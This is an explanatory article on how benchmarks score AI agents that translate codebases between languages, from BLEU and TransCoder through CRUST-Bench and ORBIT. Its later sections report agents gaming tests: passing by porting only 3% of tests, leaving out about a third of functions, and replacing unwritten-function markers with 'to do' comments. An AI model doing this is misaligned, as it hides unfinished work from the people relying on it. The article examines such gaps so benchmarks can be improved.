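# Benchmarks for AI agents that translate whole codebases between programming languages

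## What translating a codebase means and how a translation can be checked

Translating a codebase means rewriting a complete program in another programming language while keeping what the program does. The original is the source program, and the language of the rewrite is the target language. *A Comprehensive Survey on Benchmarks and Solutions in Software Engineering* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) includes functional equivalence to the source in its definition of code translation. Programmers used to do most of this work by hand, sometimes with conversion tools, but coding agents now attempt it on whole programs. A coding agent is a language model that reads and edits files and runs commands in a loop, through client software called a harness.

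In benchmarks for this task, an agent translates a program into another programming language. The benchmarks test whether the translation builds, whether it behaves like the original and, in some cases, whether it is good code.

### Why organisations translate code

Of the motives for translating a codebase, memory safety has the most official backing. C and C++ programmers must manage memory themselves, and attackers can exploit a program that writes past the end of a buffer or uses memory it has already released. The Rust compiler rejects code that breaks its rules about which part of a program owns each piece of memory. *TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators* (Okhravi, Ogden and colleagues, 2026) recounts two decades of attempts to make C safe enough without changing languages, including hardened memory allocators, sandboxes and static analysis. Each helped in some cases,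 but none eliminated memory errors. CISA's *New Guidance Released for Reducing Memory-Related Vulnerabilities* (2025), issued with the US National Security Agency, likewise calls memory-safe languages the most comprehensive mitigation available. The US defence research agency DARPA funds a programme called TRACTOR to automate the translation of old C code into Rust, and Okhravi and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory run its tests.

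Google's Android data give an idea of how much safer Rust can be than C and C++. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports one potential memory-safety vulnerability, caught before release, in roughly 5 million lines of Rust. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with a historical rate of about 1,000 per million for Android's C and C++. The Rust rate is rough because it rests on a single near-miss. It also comes from a strategy of writing new code in Rust, so it is much weaker evidence about C translated into Rust by a machine than about the language itself.

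Other teams translate for speed. Microsoft moved the TypeScript compiler, which had run as JavaScript, to Go, a language that compiles to native machine code. *Announcing TypeScript 7.0* (2026) reports that full builds are typically 8 to 12 times faster, and that compiling the source of the VS Code editor takes 10.6 seconds instead of 125.7. The team followed the old compiler's structure and logic as closely as it could so that the two would give the same results.

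Some codebases are written in languages that few people still know. According to GAO's *Information Technology* (2025), a report from the US government's audit office, eight of the eleven federal systems most in need of modernisation use outdated languages. The Treasury's two systems run on COBOL and assembly code and are 51 and 59 years old. Agencies struggle to hire people who can maintain such systems and may have to pay them a premium. Banks have the same problem. Morgan Stanley told CIO Dive that its in-house AI platform had helped it move more than 17 million lines of COBOL, Natural and Perl into languages such as Java and Python.

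The reason for translating a codebase affects how the result should be judged. A bank that wants code its staff can maintain gains little from a Java program that reads like COBOL, even if its output is entirely correct.

### Transpilers, language models and coding agents

A rule-based transpiler parses the source program and applies a fixed rule to each construct. C2Rust, the starting point for much of the research on C to Rust, aims mainly to preserve functionality, so that the original's test suite still passes. To do this, it stays very close to the C. Its output is unsafe Rust, meaning Rust in marked blocks where the compiler's memory-safety guarantees do not fully apply, and the translated files call one another through C's interface instead of as ordinary Rust modules. *C2RustXW* (2026) puts the unsafe share of rule-based output at roughly 70% to 99%. Developers sometimes clean up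 this output afterwards. The C2Rust project's list of uses includes a video decoder, rav1d, that developers have brought to fully safe Rust, and a YAML parser that is still wholly unsafe.

A language model generates the translation as text, without a transpiler's fixed rules. According to *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (2026), this lets the model depart from the structure of the C code, which makes safe and natural-looking Rust possible. It also makes the translation less dependable than a transpiler's. A model can translate two files with conflicting assumptions about the interface between them, and the Rust compiler rejects much of what it writes for breaking ownership rules. Researchers have therefore built pipelines around the models.

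*Translating Large-Scale C Repositories to Idiomatic Rust* (Dehghan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) presents a pipeline called Rustine. It first rewrites the C to replace pointer arithmetic with array indexing, then works out which parts of the program depend on which. Next, it asks a model to translate the code and feeds errors back for repair. All 23 translated test programs compiled, the largest 13,200 lines long, at an average cost of $0.48 each. An earlier system, Syzygy, spent about $800 on a program of 2,937 lines.

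A coding agent is given the whole translation task at once. It chooses which files to read and how to lay out the new program, runs the compiler, reads the errors and tries again. If it is unsure how the original handles an unusual input, it can run the original to find out. Because nobody fixes the steps in advance, an agent can redesign a program in a way no transpiler could, but it can also look for a way to pass the tests without translating anything.

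### The parts of a benchmark

Hong, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *SWE Refactor Bench*, write a migration task as six items:

τ = (R_A, Σ_A → Σ_B, O, I, E, B)

R_A is the source program, a working version of a real repository frozen at one commit. Σ_A → Σ_B is the change, for instance from C to Rust. O is the observable interface, the part of the program that can be inspected from outside. I is the instruction to the agent, E is the software environment and B is the time budget. The evaluator withholds the tests and the rule that turns test results into a score from the agent.

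*RepoMod-Bench* (Li, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) is a concrete example. The agent works in a Docker container, an isolated environment with the compilers and other tools for both languages. One folder holds the complete source program, and an empty one is for the translation. The prompt gives the exact build and run commands and requires identical behaviour, including every flag and option. The agent has four hours. The evaluators then run the same build command, copy in tests that the agent has never seen, and record whether the program built and what share of the tests it passed (its pass rate).

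Small choices in a benchmark's setup change what its scores mean. Li and colleagues left the network on so that agents could download packages. One of their tasks is to rewrite the JSON tool jq from C into Go, and because a public Go version already exists, they have to forbid copying it in the prompt. Hong and colleagues cut off network access and allow 12 to 30 hours for a translation between languages. A model's pass rate on one benchmark therefore does not carry over to the other.

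### The original program as specification

Evaluators like translation because the source program is an executable specification. When a test of code generation describes a program in English, the description leaves gaps that two competent programmers will fill differently. In a translation task, anyone who wants to know what the new program should print can run the old one. Hong and colleagues built their fixed tests by running calls against the original and storing its output as the expected answer. Li and colleagues adapted each project's existing tests and kept a suite only if the original passed all of it.

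The specification includes the original's bugs. Okhravi and colleagues treat the compiled C program on their test machine as the reference, even where the C standard leaves a result open. Teams that translate software for real use do not always want to preserve the original's behavior so exactly. When a TypeScript type extracted the first character of a string that began with an emoji, the old compiler split the emoji into two meaningless halves. TypeScript 7 keeps it whole. Microsoft made this change on purpose and lists it as a breaking change, but a strict equivalence test would count it as an error.

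### Functional equivalence

Two programs are functionally equivalent when they show the same observable behaviour on every input. Write P for the source program, Q for the translation, X for the set of all possible inputs, and obs(P, x) for everything an outsider can see when P runs on the input x. Then P and Q are equivalent if

obs(P, x) = obs(Q, x) for every x in X.

Whether a translation is equivalent to the original depends on which behavior counts as observable. Okhravi and colleagues compare the program's output, error messages and return code, and for a library, the state it passes back to its caller. An extended test format adds the files that a program creates, changes or deletes. The definition of equivalence doesn't include running time, so a translation can count as equivalent even if it is too slow to use.

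*ReCodeAgent* (2026) uses a stricter definition, which pairs each function in the source program with one in the translation and requires both to behave the same on all corresponding inputs. An agent that merged two functions into one would break that rule, even though users would see no difference. The whole-program definition suits agents better because it lets them structure the translated code differently.

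Either way, the claim covers every input, so a single input on which the two programs differ, called a counterexample, disproves equivalence. Matching results can't prove it, because there are too many inputs to try. For example, a function of two 64-bit integers has 2^128 possible input pairs, about 3.4 × 10^38. A mathematical proof could in principle cover them all, but Dehghan and colleagues note that formal methods still struggle to scale to a whole repository. That leaves testing, which supports a weaker claim. Okhravi and colleagues do not claim logical equivalence, and describe correctness as "bounded by the coverage of the test suite".

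### Kinds of test

A unit test calls one function or class directly, so it must be written in the same language as the program. When a codebase is translated from Python to Rust, its unit tests must be translated too, and a failure may then come from a mistake in the test rather than in the program. Unit tests also call particular functions with particular arguments, so the agent is not free to reorganise the code.

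An end-to-end test runs the whole program with certain arguments and input, then compares the output and exit status with the expected ones. The same test works on a C original and a Go translation. However, the program's interface must be the same in every language, so Li and colleagues had to exclude graphical programs and libraries that require language-specific bindings. A failed end-to-end test also gives little indication of where the fault is in the code.

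Test coverage is the share of a program's code that a test suite runs, usually given as a percentage of lines or functions. The suites behind Rustine's results ran 72.2% of lines on average, so they could miss mistranslations in more than a quarter of the code. Coverage can also overstate how much a suite checks. Dehghan and colleagues point to existing suites whose tests contain no assertions, the statements that compare a result with an expected value. Such tests raise coverage but check little more than whether the code crashes. The researchers therefore added assertions by hand and scored the translations on those. The translations passed 1,063,099 of 1,221,192 assertions, which the paper reports as 87% functional equivalence. Strictly, this is a pass rate, because two programs are either equivalent or not.

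Differential testing runs the original and the translation on the same inputs and compares the results. Nobody has to write down expected answers, so a machine can generate millions of inputs. How many differences the testing finds depends on which inputs the machine generates.

### A worked example

This Python function returns the midpoint of two whole numbers, rounded to a whole number:

```python
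def midpoint(a, b):
    return (a + b) // 2
```

A translator that goes symbol by symbol might produce this Rust:

```rust
fn midpoint(a: i64, b: i64) -> i64 {
    (a + b) / 2
}
```

Both functions return 7 for the test input (4, 10), so the pass rate is 100%. Coverage is also 100% because the test runs the only line of code.

For the inputs (-10, 3), the sum is -7 and half of it is -3.5. Python's `//` operator performs floor division, which *PEP 238* defines as the floor of the true quotient, so Python returns -4. Integer division in Rust "rounds towards zero", according to the Rust documentation, so the translation returns -3. Python rounds down so that the remainder is never negative when the divisor is positive, according to an explanation in PyCoder's Weekly. Here -7 = 2 × (-4) + 1, whereas rounding towards zero would leave a remainder of -1.

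For sums that fit in 64 bits, the two functions disagree exactly when a + b is negative and odd. If a differential test draws both numbers at random between -1,000 and 1,000, about a quarter of the pairs expose the error, and ten pairs will catch it roughly 94% of the time. If it draws only positive numbers, as a tester thinking of prices or array positions might, it will not catch the error however many pairs it tries. Full coverage did not help, because coverage measures which lines run and the error depends on the input values. Hong and colleagues found the same weakness in real test suites when they searched for differences beyond their own fixed tests.

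The translator might see the counterexample and replace `/ 2` with `.div_euclid(2)`, which for a divisor of 2 rounds the way Python does. Every test above would then pass, but the functions would still not be equivalent. When a and b are both 2^62, Python returns 2^62 because its integers grow as needed. In Rust, the sum is one more than the largest value a 64-bit signed integer can hold. A debug build stops with an error, while a release build with default settings wraps the sum to a negative number and returns -2^62.

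### What behaviour leaves open

Even a perfect behavioural test cannot show whether the old code was really replaced. The unchanged source program passes every behavioural test because it supplied the expected answers, and Hong and colleagues point out that adding more tests cannot change this. A few lines of Rust that launch the old C program would score just as well.

A translation can also be judged on the quality of its code. DARPA's *Translating All C to Rust* program calls for idiomatic code, with the quality and style that a skilled Rust developer would produce. A transliteration, which copies the original's structure statement by statement into the new syntax, can match the C program on every input and still keep nearly all of its code in unsafe blocks. An end-to-end test can't distinguish it from idiomatic Rust because both programs print the same output.

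## 2020 to 2024: scoring the translation of single functions

Until about 2020, most researchers who built code translators scored them by comparing the text of the translated code with a programmer's translation, without running the code. Over the next four years they began to run it, gathered much larger sets of test programs, and found that models that did well on short programs failed almost completely on real projects.

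### Comparing the text

The usual score was BLEU, which comes from research on translating human languages. It counts how many short runs of tokens (names, keywords and symbols) in the model's output also occur in the reference translation. If p₁ to p₄ are the matching shares for runs of one to four tokens, then

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP is a penalty for outputs shorter than the reference, and researchers usually multiply the result by 100. Suppose the reference translation of some function into Java is

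```java
int larger(int a, int b) { return a > b ? a : b; }
```

and two models produce these versions:

```java
int larger(int a, int b) { return a < b ? a : b; }
int larger(int a, int b) { return Math.max(a, b); }
```

The version with `<` returns the smaller number, but it scores about 86 because only one of its 20 tokens differs from the reference. The version with `Math.max` is correct for every input but scores about 54.

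Nguyen (2019), in *Does BLEU Score Work for Code Migration?*, compared BLEU scores with human judgements of whether translated code kept its meaning. The correlation was 0.583, which Nguyen considered too weak for BLEU to be used as a measure of translation quality.

One response was to make the text comparison more sensitive to code. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *CodeBLEU*, combined four scores:

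CodeBLEU = α·BLEU + β·BLEU_weight + γ·Match_ast + δ·Match_df

BLEU_weight counts keywords such as `return` five times as heavily as other tokens. Match_ast compares the syntax trees of the two programs and ignores variable names. Match_df compares data flow, meaning which variables each value comes from. In one example from the CodeBLEU paper, a function that should return `y` returns `x`. It scores 95.47 on BLEU and its syntax tree matches perfectly, but its data flow differs. The data-flow score would not catch the mistake in `larger`, because the result still comes from `a` or `b`.

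Ren and colleagues checked CodeBLEU against ratings from ten programmers. For Java to C#, its correlation with the ratings was 0.970, against 0.940 for BLEU. Each correlation was calculated from the average scores of only four systems, one of which was human programmers, whose BLEU score of 81.14 was less than a point above the best model's. A highly rated translation may also behave incorrectly. *Improving ChatGPT Prompt for Code Generation* (2023) examined 100 of ChatGPT's C#-to-Java translations and found 59 functionally equivalent to the reference.

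Text scores remained in use because they were easy to compute. Ren and colleagues objected to running translations because this requires a compiler and a test set-up for every language. Most researchers have since accepted this extra work, and *Enhancing LLM-Based Code Translation with Verified Multi-Semantic Representations* (2026) uses CodeBLEU only to supplement test results.

### Running the function

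The change came with TransCoder, a translation model for C++, Java and Python from Facebook AI Research. Lachaux, Roziere and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Translation of Programming Languages*, trained it on open-source code from GitHub without any paired translations. To score it, they introduced computational accuracy, the share of functions for which

Q_i(x) = R_i(x) for every x in T_i

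Q_i is the model's translation of function i, R_i is a programmer's version in the target language, and T_i is a set of test inputs. This resembles the definition of functional equivalence, but uses ten inputs instead of all possible inputs.

The functions came from GeeksforGeeks, a website with solutions to coding problems in several languages. Lachaux and colleagues collected 852 that existed in all three languages and split them into validation and test sets. They generated ten random inputs for each function and manually checked any that returned the same output for all ten. Between 463 and 481 test functions per language had working tests.

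| Direction | Exact match with reference (%) | BLEU | Computational accuracy, one answer (%) | At least one of 25 answers correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C++ to Java | 3.1 | 85.4 | 60.9 | 74.8 |
| C++ to Python | 6.7 | 70.1 | 44.5 | 67.2 |
| Java to C++ | 24.7 | 97.0 | 80.9 | 91.6 |
| Java to Python | 3.7 | 68.1 | 35.0 | 68.7 |
| Python to C++ | 4.9 | 65.4 | 32.2 | 57.3 |
| Python to Java | 0.8 | 64.6 | 24.7 | 56.1 |

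Almost none of the C++-to-Java translations matched the reference text, but most of them worked. The last column is of limited use because picking the right answer out of 25 requires the tests. Facebook's announcement nevertheless used those figures, including "more than 90 percent" for Java to C++.

Computational accuracy can miss errors because it compares a translation with the programmer's version in the target language and never runs the original. For example, TransCoder wrongly translated the C++ expression `(a + b) / 2` into Python with `/`, which can give a fraction. Lachaux and colleagues list a version with `//` as correct. But `//` rounds down, while C++ rounds towards zero, as Rust does, so this version has the same fault as the midpoint example. The test would not detect the fault if the programmer's Python function also used `//`, because the two would agree on every input.

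The test functions were also very simple. Davis (2020), in *The test set for the TransCoder system*, found that they averaged about 11 lines, never defined a class, and almost never called another function from the same program. Of the first 100 Java examples, 45 used only features that students learn in their first month or so. Java and C++ are nearly identical at that level, which probably explains much of the 80.9% score. The test was also narrow, because all the GeeksforGeeks functions could run without creating an object first, while only 15% of the Java functions in Lachaux and colleagues' GitHub data could.

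### Programming contests as a source of tests

Researchers next wanted more programs and more languages. They got both from programming contests, where contestants solve the same problem in different languages and an automatic judge runs every submission.

*CodeNet* (Puri, Kung and colleagues, 2021) contains nearly 14 million submissions in 55 languages from two judging sites, AIZU and AtCoder. Every submission is a single file, and most contain one function. Only 53.6% passed the judge, so anyone building a translation test from it must first remove the failures. Puri and colleagues warned that the collection was unsuitable for studying business software interfaces or advanced design patterns.

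*AVATAR* (Ahmad, Tushar and colleagues, 2021) collects Java and Python solutions to 9,515 problems, 250 of which have unit tests. Models of the time did much worse on whole programs than on single functions. After further training on AVATAR's paired solutions, PLBART correctly translated 68.9% of TransCoder's test functions from Java to Python, but 6.8% of whole contest programs. From Python to Java, it correctly translated 0.8% of whole programs, despite a BLEU score of 69.7.

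The collections grew again in 2023 with *xCodeEval* (Khan, Bari and colleagues, 2023), which used 7,514 problems from the contest site Codeforces, about 50 tests per problem, and a system that could run code in 11 languages. Given five attempts at each program, gpt-3.5-turbo translated about 45% correctly on average. The results also suggested contamination, meaning that a model has seen the test problems or their solutions during training. The model's success at writing C++ solutions from problem descriptions fell sharply on problems published after its training data ended in September 2021.

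*CodeTransOcean* (Yan, Tian and colleagues, 2023) took its programs from a website that shows how to do the same task in many languages, rather than from programming contests. Its 45 languages include COBOL, Fortran and Ada, which matter to organisations with old systems. ChatGPT translated 48.57% of a 350-program sample into working Python at the first attempt. Yan and colleagues also measured success after each round in which the model saw its errors and tried again.

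### *Lost in Translation*

By then, general language models had largely replaced specialised translators such as TransCoder. *Lost in Translation* (Pan, Sankar and colleagues, 2023) tested seven language models, of which GPT-4 was the strongest. The other six, each with 13 to 16 billion parameters, were three open general models (Llama 2, Vicuna and Airoboros) and three models built for code (StarCoder, CodeGeeX and CodeGen).

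Each model received 6,197 translation tasks involving C, C++, Go, Java and Python. Most of the programs came from CodeNet and AVATAR, and 164 Python functions came from EvalPlus. To see how the models handled real software, Pan and colleagues added two libraries for processing command-line options, Apache Commons CLI in Java and Click in Python. A translation succeeded if it compiled, ran without crashing and passed the tests.

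| Source of the code | Tasks | GPT-4 (%) | StarCoder (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeNet | 4,000 | 82.0 | 37.3 |
| AVATAR | 1,996 | 61.5 | 13.0 |
| EvalPlus | 164 | 79.3 | 22.0 |
| Commons CLI | 22 | 13.6 | 0.0 |
| Click | 15 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Average of the five rows | | 47.3 | 14.5 |

The paper's best-known result is that average success ranged from 2.1% to 47.3% across the models. These averages give the 15 Click files as much weight as the 4,000 CodeNet tasks. If every task counts once, GPT-4 failed 1,558 of 6,197 tasks, a success rate of about 75%. However, some of the CodeNet successes were probably wrong translations, because CodeNet had only one test per program and models failed more often on the datasets with more tests per program.

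Across all seven models, 77.8% of failed translations did not compile. Another 13.4% gave wrong results, 8.4% crashed and 0.4% never finished. Eight people then spent about 630 hours sorting the bugs in GPT-4's failures into 15 categories:

- Data handling accounted for 33.5% of bugs. More than half of these were mistakes in reading input. Others came from choosing the wrong type, such as replacing Python's 64-bit `float` with Java's 32-bit `Float`.
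- Differences between the languages accounted for 30.5%. Usually the translation broke a rule of the target language, for example by leaving an unused import in Go, which Go's compiler rejects.
- Missing dependencies and faulty logic accounted for 24.2%, with missing imports the most common.
- The rest came from the limits of the model, such as running out of space for its answer, or from the experiment's set-up.

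This list reflects the contest programs, which read their data as text input. Input mistakes were the most common data bug, but Pan and colleagues found none in the two libraries. The most frequent bugs there came from model limits (29.4%), missing imports (27.4%) and code that the model had left out (15.7%).

GPT-4 succeeded on three of the 37 library files (8.1%), and the other models succeeded on none. Even 8.1% is generous, because the three files were tiny Commons CLI classes that counted as successes because Python accepted their syntax. No library translation got as far as running the tests. GPT-4 could handle only 8,192 tokens at once, so the researchers had to split the libraries into classes and files and translate each separately. For nine Click files, GPT-4 returned an explanation of why the translation was difficult or infeasible.

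When GPT-4 received its failed translation with the error message, its success rate rose by 12.33 percentage points. A second round added only 1.7 points. Compilation errors were the easiest to repair, and the first round completely fixed 58% of them, but it fixed fewer than half of the translations that gave wrong results. Coding agents now feed errors back to the model automatically.

Pan and colleagues also compared GPT-4 with the transpiler C2Rust on 200 C programs from CodeNet. C2Rust translated 95% successfully and GPT-4 61%, but all of C2Rust's output was unsafe Rust, while only three of GPT-4's programs were unsafe.

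### How current models do on these tests

The established function-level tests no longer separate the best models. *TREAT* (2025) reports a success rate of 97.9% for GPT-5 on translation between Python and Java, and up to 99.0% on PolyHumanEval, a multilingual set of short functions. Developers have since released stronger models, which these tests cannot rank because only one or two points are left to gain.

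The tests still distinguish weaker models. In one comparison in *CodeTransBenchmark* (2026), success rates ranged from 16.08% to 87.44% on CodeNet programs and from 4.48% to 60.99% on AVATAR. Every model in *Revisiting the Role of Natural Language Code Comments in Code Translation* (2026) did worse on CodeTransOcean than on either CodeNet or AVATAR.

*Bridging Functional Correctness and Runtime Efficiency Gaps in LLM-Based Code Translation* (2026) introduces SwiftBench, which updates the contest format by using problems published between June and October 2025 to reduce contamination. It also tests speed, because CodeNet's inputs are often too small to reveal slow translations. These changes improve the testing of short programs, but SwiftBench still does not test the translation of whole codebases.

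### What a test of one function leaves out

In a codebase, a change to one file can break another. Java allows several methods to share a name if their parameters differ, and Commons CLI does this often. Python keeps only the last method defined with a given name in a class. GPT-4 sometimes gave the Python methods different names, which is reasonable, but then every call to them elsewhere in the library must change. Testing the translated file alone would not show whether those calls had been updated.

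A codebase also needs build files, which tell the compiler what to compile and which libraries to include. *ParEval-Repo* (2025) tests models on a related task, moving scientific programs between systems for parallel computing. It scores each model's code once with a build file written by a person and once with the model's own. The models did substantially worse when they also had to write the build file.

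Contest programs rarely need more than the standard library, but real projects use outside libraries. Pan and colleagues point out that the target language may have no equivalent for these. The translator must then write the missing functionality or find a workaround.

Function-level tests also settle design decisions that an agent translating a codebase must make itself. TransCoder's tests assumed that the translated function took the same arguments in the same order as the original. CodeGeeX's developers went further and gave the model the imports, class declaration and method signature of the correct answer. When Pan and colleagues removed this help, CodeGeeX's success rate on its developers' own test set fell from 25.6% to 0.02%.

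*ClassEval-T* (2024) tested the translation of whole classes, whose methods depend on one another, in Python, C++ and Java. Around the same time, other researchers began building the first benchmarks from entire repositories.

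## Late 2024 to 2025: the first whole-repository benchmarks and their ported unit tests

The obvious way to check a translated repository is to port its unit tests to the target language and run them. Whoever ports the tests needs to know the names used in the translation, which was mostly not a concern for single-function benchmarks.

One translator may turn a Java method named `getPixels()` into `GetPixels()`, following the C# convention of capitalising method names, while another keeps the Java spelling and a third uses a property called `Pixels`. All three versions can behave identically, but a ported test that calls `GetPixels()` compiles only against the first. C# compiles a test project as a unit, so this one mismatch also stops every other test in the project from running.

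Repairing the tests by hand for every new translation is impractical when comparing a dozen models. Benchmark builders can instead tell translators in advance which names and types to use. Between November 2024 and April 2025, four research teams published benchmarks that dealt with this problem in different ways.

### RepoTransBench: many repositories, many languages

The largest of the four is RepoTransBench. Its first version, a December 2024 preprint, had 100 repositories to translate from Python to Java. In the journal version, *RepoTransBench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) expanded it to 1,897 repository samples in 13 language pairs. Each sample has a test suite that runs automatically. They also built an agent framework, RepoTransAgent, to attempt the tasks. The best method they tried succeeded on 32.8% of the samples.

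The success rates behind that average varied widely with the direction of translation. Languages such as Java and Rust are statically typed, meaning the compiler must know the type of every variable before the program runs. Python is dynamically typed and checks types only while the program runs. Translations from static to dynamic languages succeeded 45% to 63% of the time, but translations from dynamic to static languages succeeded less than 10% of the time.

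A likely reason is that a Python function such as `def total(items)` doesn't specify what type of data `items` contains. The Java version must, and `List<Integer>`, `List<Double>` and `double[]` are all reasonable choices. The person who ported the test has already chosen one, and a translator that picks another gets a compile error and no test results. When translating from Java to Python, the translator can drop the types, and Python will run as much of the test suite as it can. Some of the gap between the two directions may therefore come from how strictly the target language requires the program's types to match the tests, and not only from how well the models translate.

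### TransRepo-Bench: a skeleton first, then one test at a time

Zhang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Skeleton-Guided-Translation*, criticized the 2024 version of RepoTransBench for scoring each repository only as a success or a failure, because a developer then cannot tell a translation with one bad method from one that is wrong throughout. Their benchmark, TransRepo-Bench, covers translation from Java to C# and scores each unit test separately.

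The translator receives the Java repository and a C# skeleton of the finished program, and has to write the method bodies. The skeleton contains all the files, classes and method signatures, but each method body is the least code that will compile: `return 0;` for a whole number, `return null;` for an object, and nothing for a constructor. In the skeleton of `FrameBuffer`, for example, `GetPixels()` returns an empty array, and `GetIndex(x, y)`, a private helper that turns coordinates into a position in the array, returns 0.

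To make the skeletons, Zhang and colleagues removed the bodies of the Java methods and asked GPT-4o to translate what was left. They also had it port the unit tests to NUnit, a C# testing framework. Most of the translated skeletons and many of the tests did not compile. Repairing the skeletons by hand took 25 minutes to four and a half hours each, and about 23 hours for all 13 tasks, even though the projects are only 351 to 1,605 lines long. All of the projects come from one library of textbook design patterns, which Zhang and colleagues chose for its clean code and thorough tests. The tests cover at least 90% of each project.

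The skeleton also lets the evaluator score a translation that does not compile. For each unit test, the evaluator finds the translated methods that the test uses, copies them into the skeleton, and builds and runs the result. Suppose the translated `Draw` method calls `getIndex` instead of `GetIndex`. Any test that uses `Draw` will fail to build, but a test that uses only `GetPixels` will still run and can pass.

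Zhang and colleagues ran six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and DeepSeek-V3, for three iterations each. Build rates ranged from 41% to 71%, but the share of tests passed never rose above 18.2%. Since the skeleton fixed the names and types, most of the code that compiled must have behaved incorrectly. Further iterations did not reliably help, and Claude 3.5's pass rate fell from 15.7% in the first iteration to 10.0% in the third.

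Scoring by test gives more detail but measures something a little artificial, since nobody would ship methods taken from a broken program and placed in one that compiles. An untouched skeleton may also score above zero, because it can pass tests that expect 0 or `null`.

Part of the case for it is that all-or-nothing scores can make steady progress look like a sudden leap. Suppose a model translates each function correctly with probability p, and its mistakes are independent. It then gets a program of k functions entirely right with probability

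p^k

CRUST-Bench uses all-or-nothing scoring, and its projects average about 31 functions. If mistakes were independent, raising the chance of translating each function correctly from 95% to 98% would raise the chance of a fully correct 31-function program from 20% to 53%. Real mistakes are not independent, so the actual increase is less steep, but small improvements per function still add up to large ones per program.

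### CRUST-Bench: interfaces written by hand

*CRUST-Bench* (Khatry, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) consists of 100 C repositories from GitHub, each to be translated into safe Rust. It includes only projects that are written entirely in C, allocate memory dynamically and come with build scripts and tests, and it excludes graphical programs. The projects average 958 lines, and the largest has 25,436.

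Four of the researchers then wrote a Rust interface for each project, with its data types and function signatures but blank function bodies, and adapted the C tests to call it. This took about an hour and a half per project, roughly 150 hours in total. They completed 20 of the projects themselves to check that the interfaces could be implemented, and passed all the tests.

One of the 100 projects is a B-tree map, a data structure that keeps its keys sorted so that a program can find them quickly. This is the C function that looks up a key:

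```c
value_t* find_value(node_t* self, void* key, size_t key_len)
```

The interface gives the translator a Rust signature with the same function name but different types:

| Part of the signature | In C | In the Rust interface |
|---|---|---|
| Node where the search starts | `node_t* self` | `&self` |
| Hash of the key | absent | `key_hash: u32` |
| Key to look up | `void* key` | `key: Vec<u8>` |
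| Length of the key | `size_t key_len` | `key_len: usize` |
| Result | `value_t*` | `Option<Value>` |

Whoever wrote the Rust signature had already made most of the design decisions. The function is now a method of a `Node` type, and `&self` means it borrows the node without taking exclusive control of it. The C key is a `void*`, a pointer to data of unknown type, which safe Rust does not allow, so the key becomes `Vec<u8>`, a list of bytes. The C function returns a pointer that may be null, so the Rust version returns `Option<Value>`, and the compiler requires callers to handle a missing value before they can use the result.

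An experienced Rust programmer might have dropped `key_len`, a leftover from C, because a `Vec<u8>` already stores its length. Many would also borrow the key as `&[u8]` so that the caller does not have to give up or copy its bytes. C code can alter the map by writing through the returned pointer, while a Rust caller that receives an `Option<Value>` normally gets a separate value.

The translator still has to write the body. The C code walks the tree by reassigning a pointer, `curr = curr -> right`. In the Rust version, several owners can share a node through `Arc`, a pointer that counts its owners, and the program must lock each node before reading it. The translator has to decide whether to loop or recurse, how long to hold each lock, what happens if a lock fails, and when to copy the value out, and many of the wrong choices don't compile.

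CRUST-Bench specifies nearly all of each program's internal structure in advance. Its interfaces average 30.9 functions per project, compared with 34.6 in the C originals. The translation must also keep the original file layout, with one Rust file for each C file.

A translation counts only if it follows the interface, builds, and passes every test. The models could see the tests. Each project has 76 test cases on average, and in the 25 projects where the researchers measured coverage, the tests covered 67% of the C code. The instructions also forbid unsafe blocks and calls to C libraries. Khatry and colleagues therefore left out C2Rust and similar transpilers, whose output could not match the safe signatures.

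The table shows how many of the 100 projects each model solved, in results published in August 2025. In the repair settings, the model had three rounds to fix its own code, using either compiler errors alone or compiler errors and failed tests.

| Model | One attempt | Repair from compiler errors | Repair from test failures too |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 19 | 31 | 48 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 | 29 | 40 |
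| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13 | 23 | 32 |
| GPT-4o | 7 | 18 | 22 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3 | 11 | 14 |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Showing the models their failed tests helped them solve more projects but often broke the build. When given only compiler errors, o3 got 68 projects to compile. Adding test failures lowered that number to 63 but raised the number of solved projects by 17. Khatry and colleagues think that test feedback encourages bolder changes that introduce new type and ownership errors.

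Khatry and colleagues also tried a coding agent, SWE-agent, which started from Claude 3.7's first translation. It solved 14 projects with a spending limit of $1 per project, 32 with $2 (the same number as the simple repair loop), and 21 with $4. They call this a plateau, but a higher limit should not make an agent solve eleven fewer projects. The drop looks more like large variation from run to run, in which case small differences between models on this benchmark mean little.

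The errors changed as the models repaired their code. In o3's first attempts, 21% of projects had ownership errors and 34% had missing functions. After repair, only 2% had ownership errors, but 27% still had missing functions, because the models ran out of space for their answers or left a comment saying that the remaining functions were similar. Repairs could also cause new errors. In a project called impcheck, Claude 3.7 left out a whole file containing a hash table. It added the missing functions in the first round of repair and a missing trait (roughly, a capability that a Rust type declares) in the second. In the third and final round it added a missing method, which broke the ownership rules.

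### What a fixed interface buys and what it costs

The main benefit of a fixed interface is that every translator faces the same tests. Without one, an agent that ports its own tests can get a perfect pass rate by porting very few. *ORBIT* (Farrukh, Palit and colleagues, April 2026) tested an ordinary coding agent that translated C projects in one go, without a supervising pipeline. The agent's translations built and passed their tests, but they contained only 64.4% of the functions, and the tests amounted to 3.0% of the original test cases. Some open-weight models also deleted the marker for an unwritten function and left a "to do" comment in its place.

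ORBIT is a pipeline that prevents this. It sorts the C functions so that each one comes after the functions it calls, translates them one at a time, and uses non-AI tools to check that each function has a real body and that the project compiles. Farrukh and colleagues ran it with an open-weight model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, on 24 CRUST-Bench programs, nearly all over 1,000 lines. They ran it once with the hand-written interfaces and once with interfaces that the pipeline generated. All 24 programs compiled in both settings, and 22 passed their tests.

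When the interface is generated, the pipeline also ports the tests, so the two scores of 91.7% come from different test suites. The equal scores are therefore weak evidence that the hand-written interfaces gave the agent little help. Even when the agent has to port all the tests, nobody outside the pipeline has checked that each ported test still checks the same behavior as the C original.

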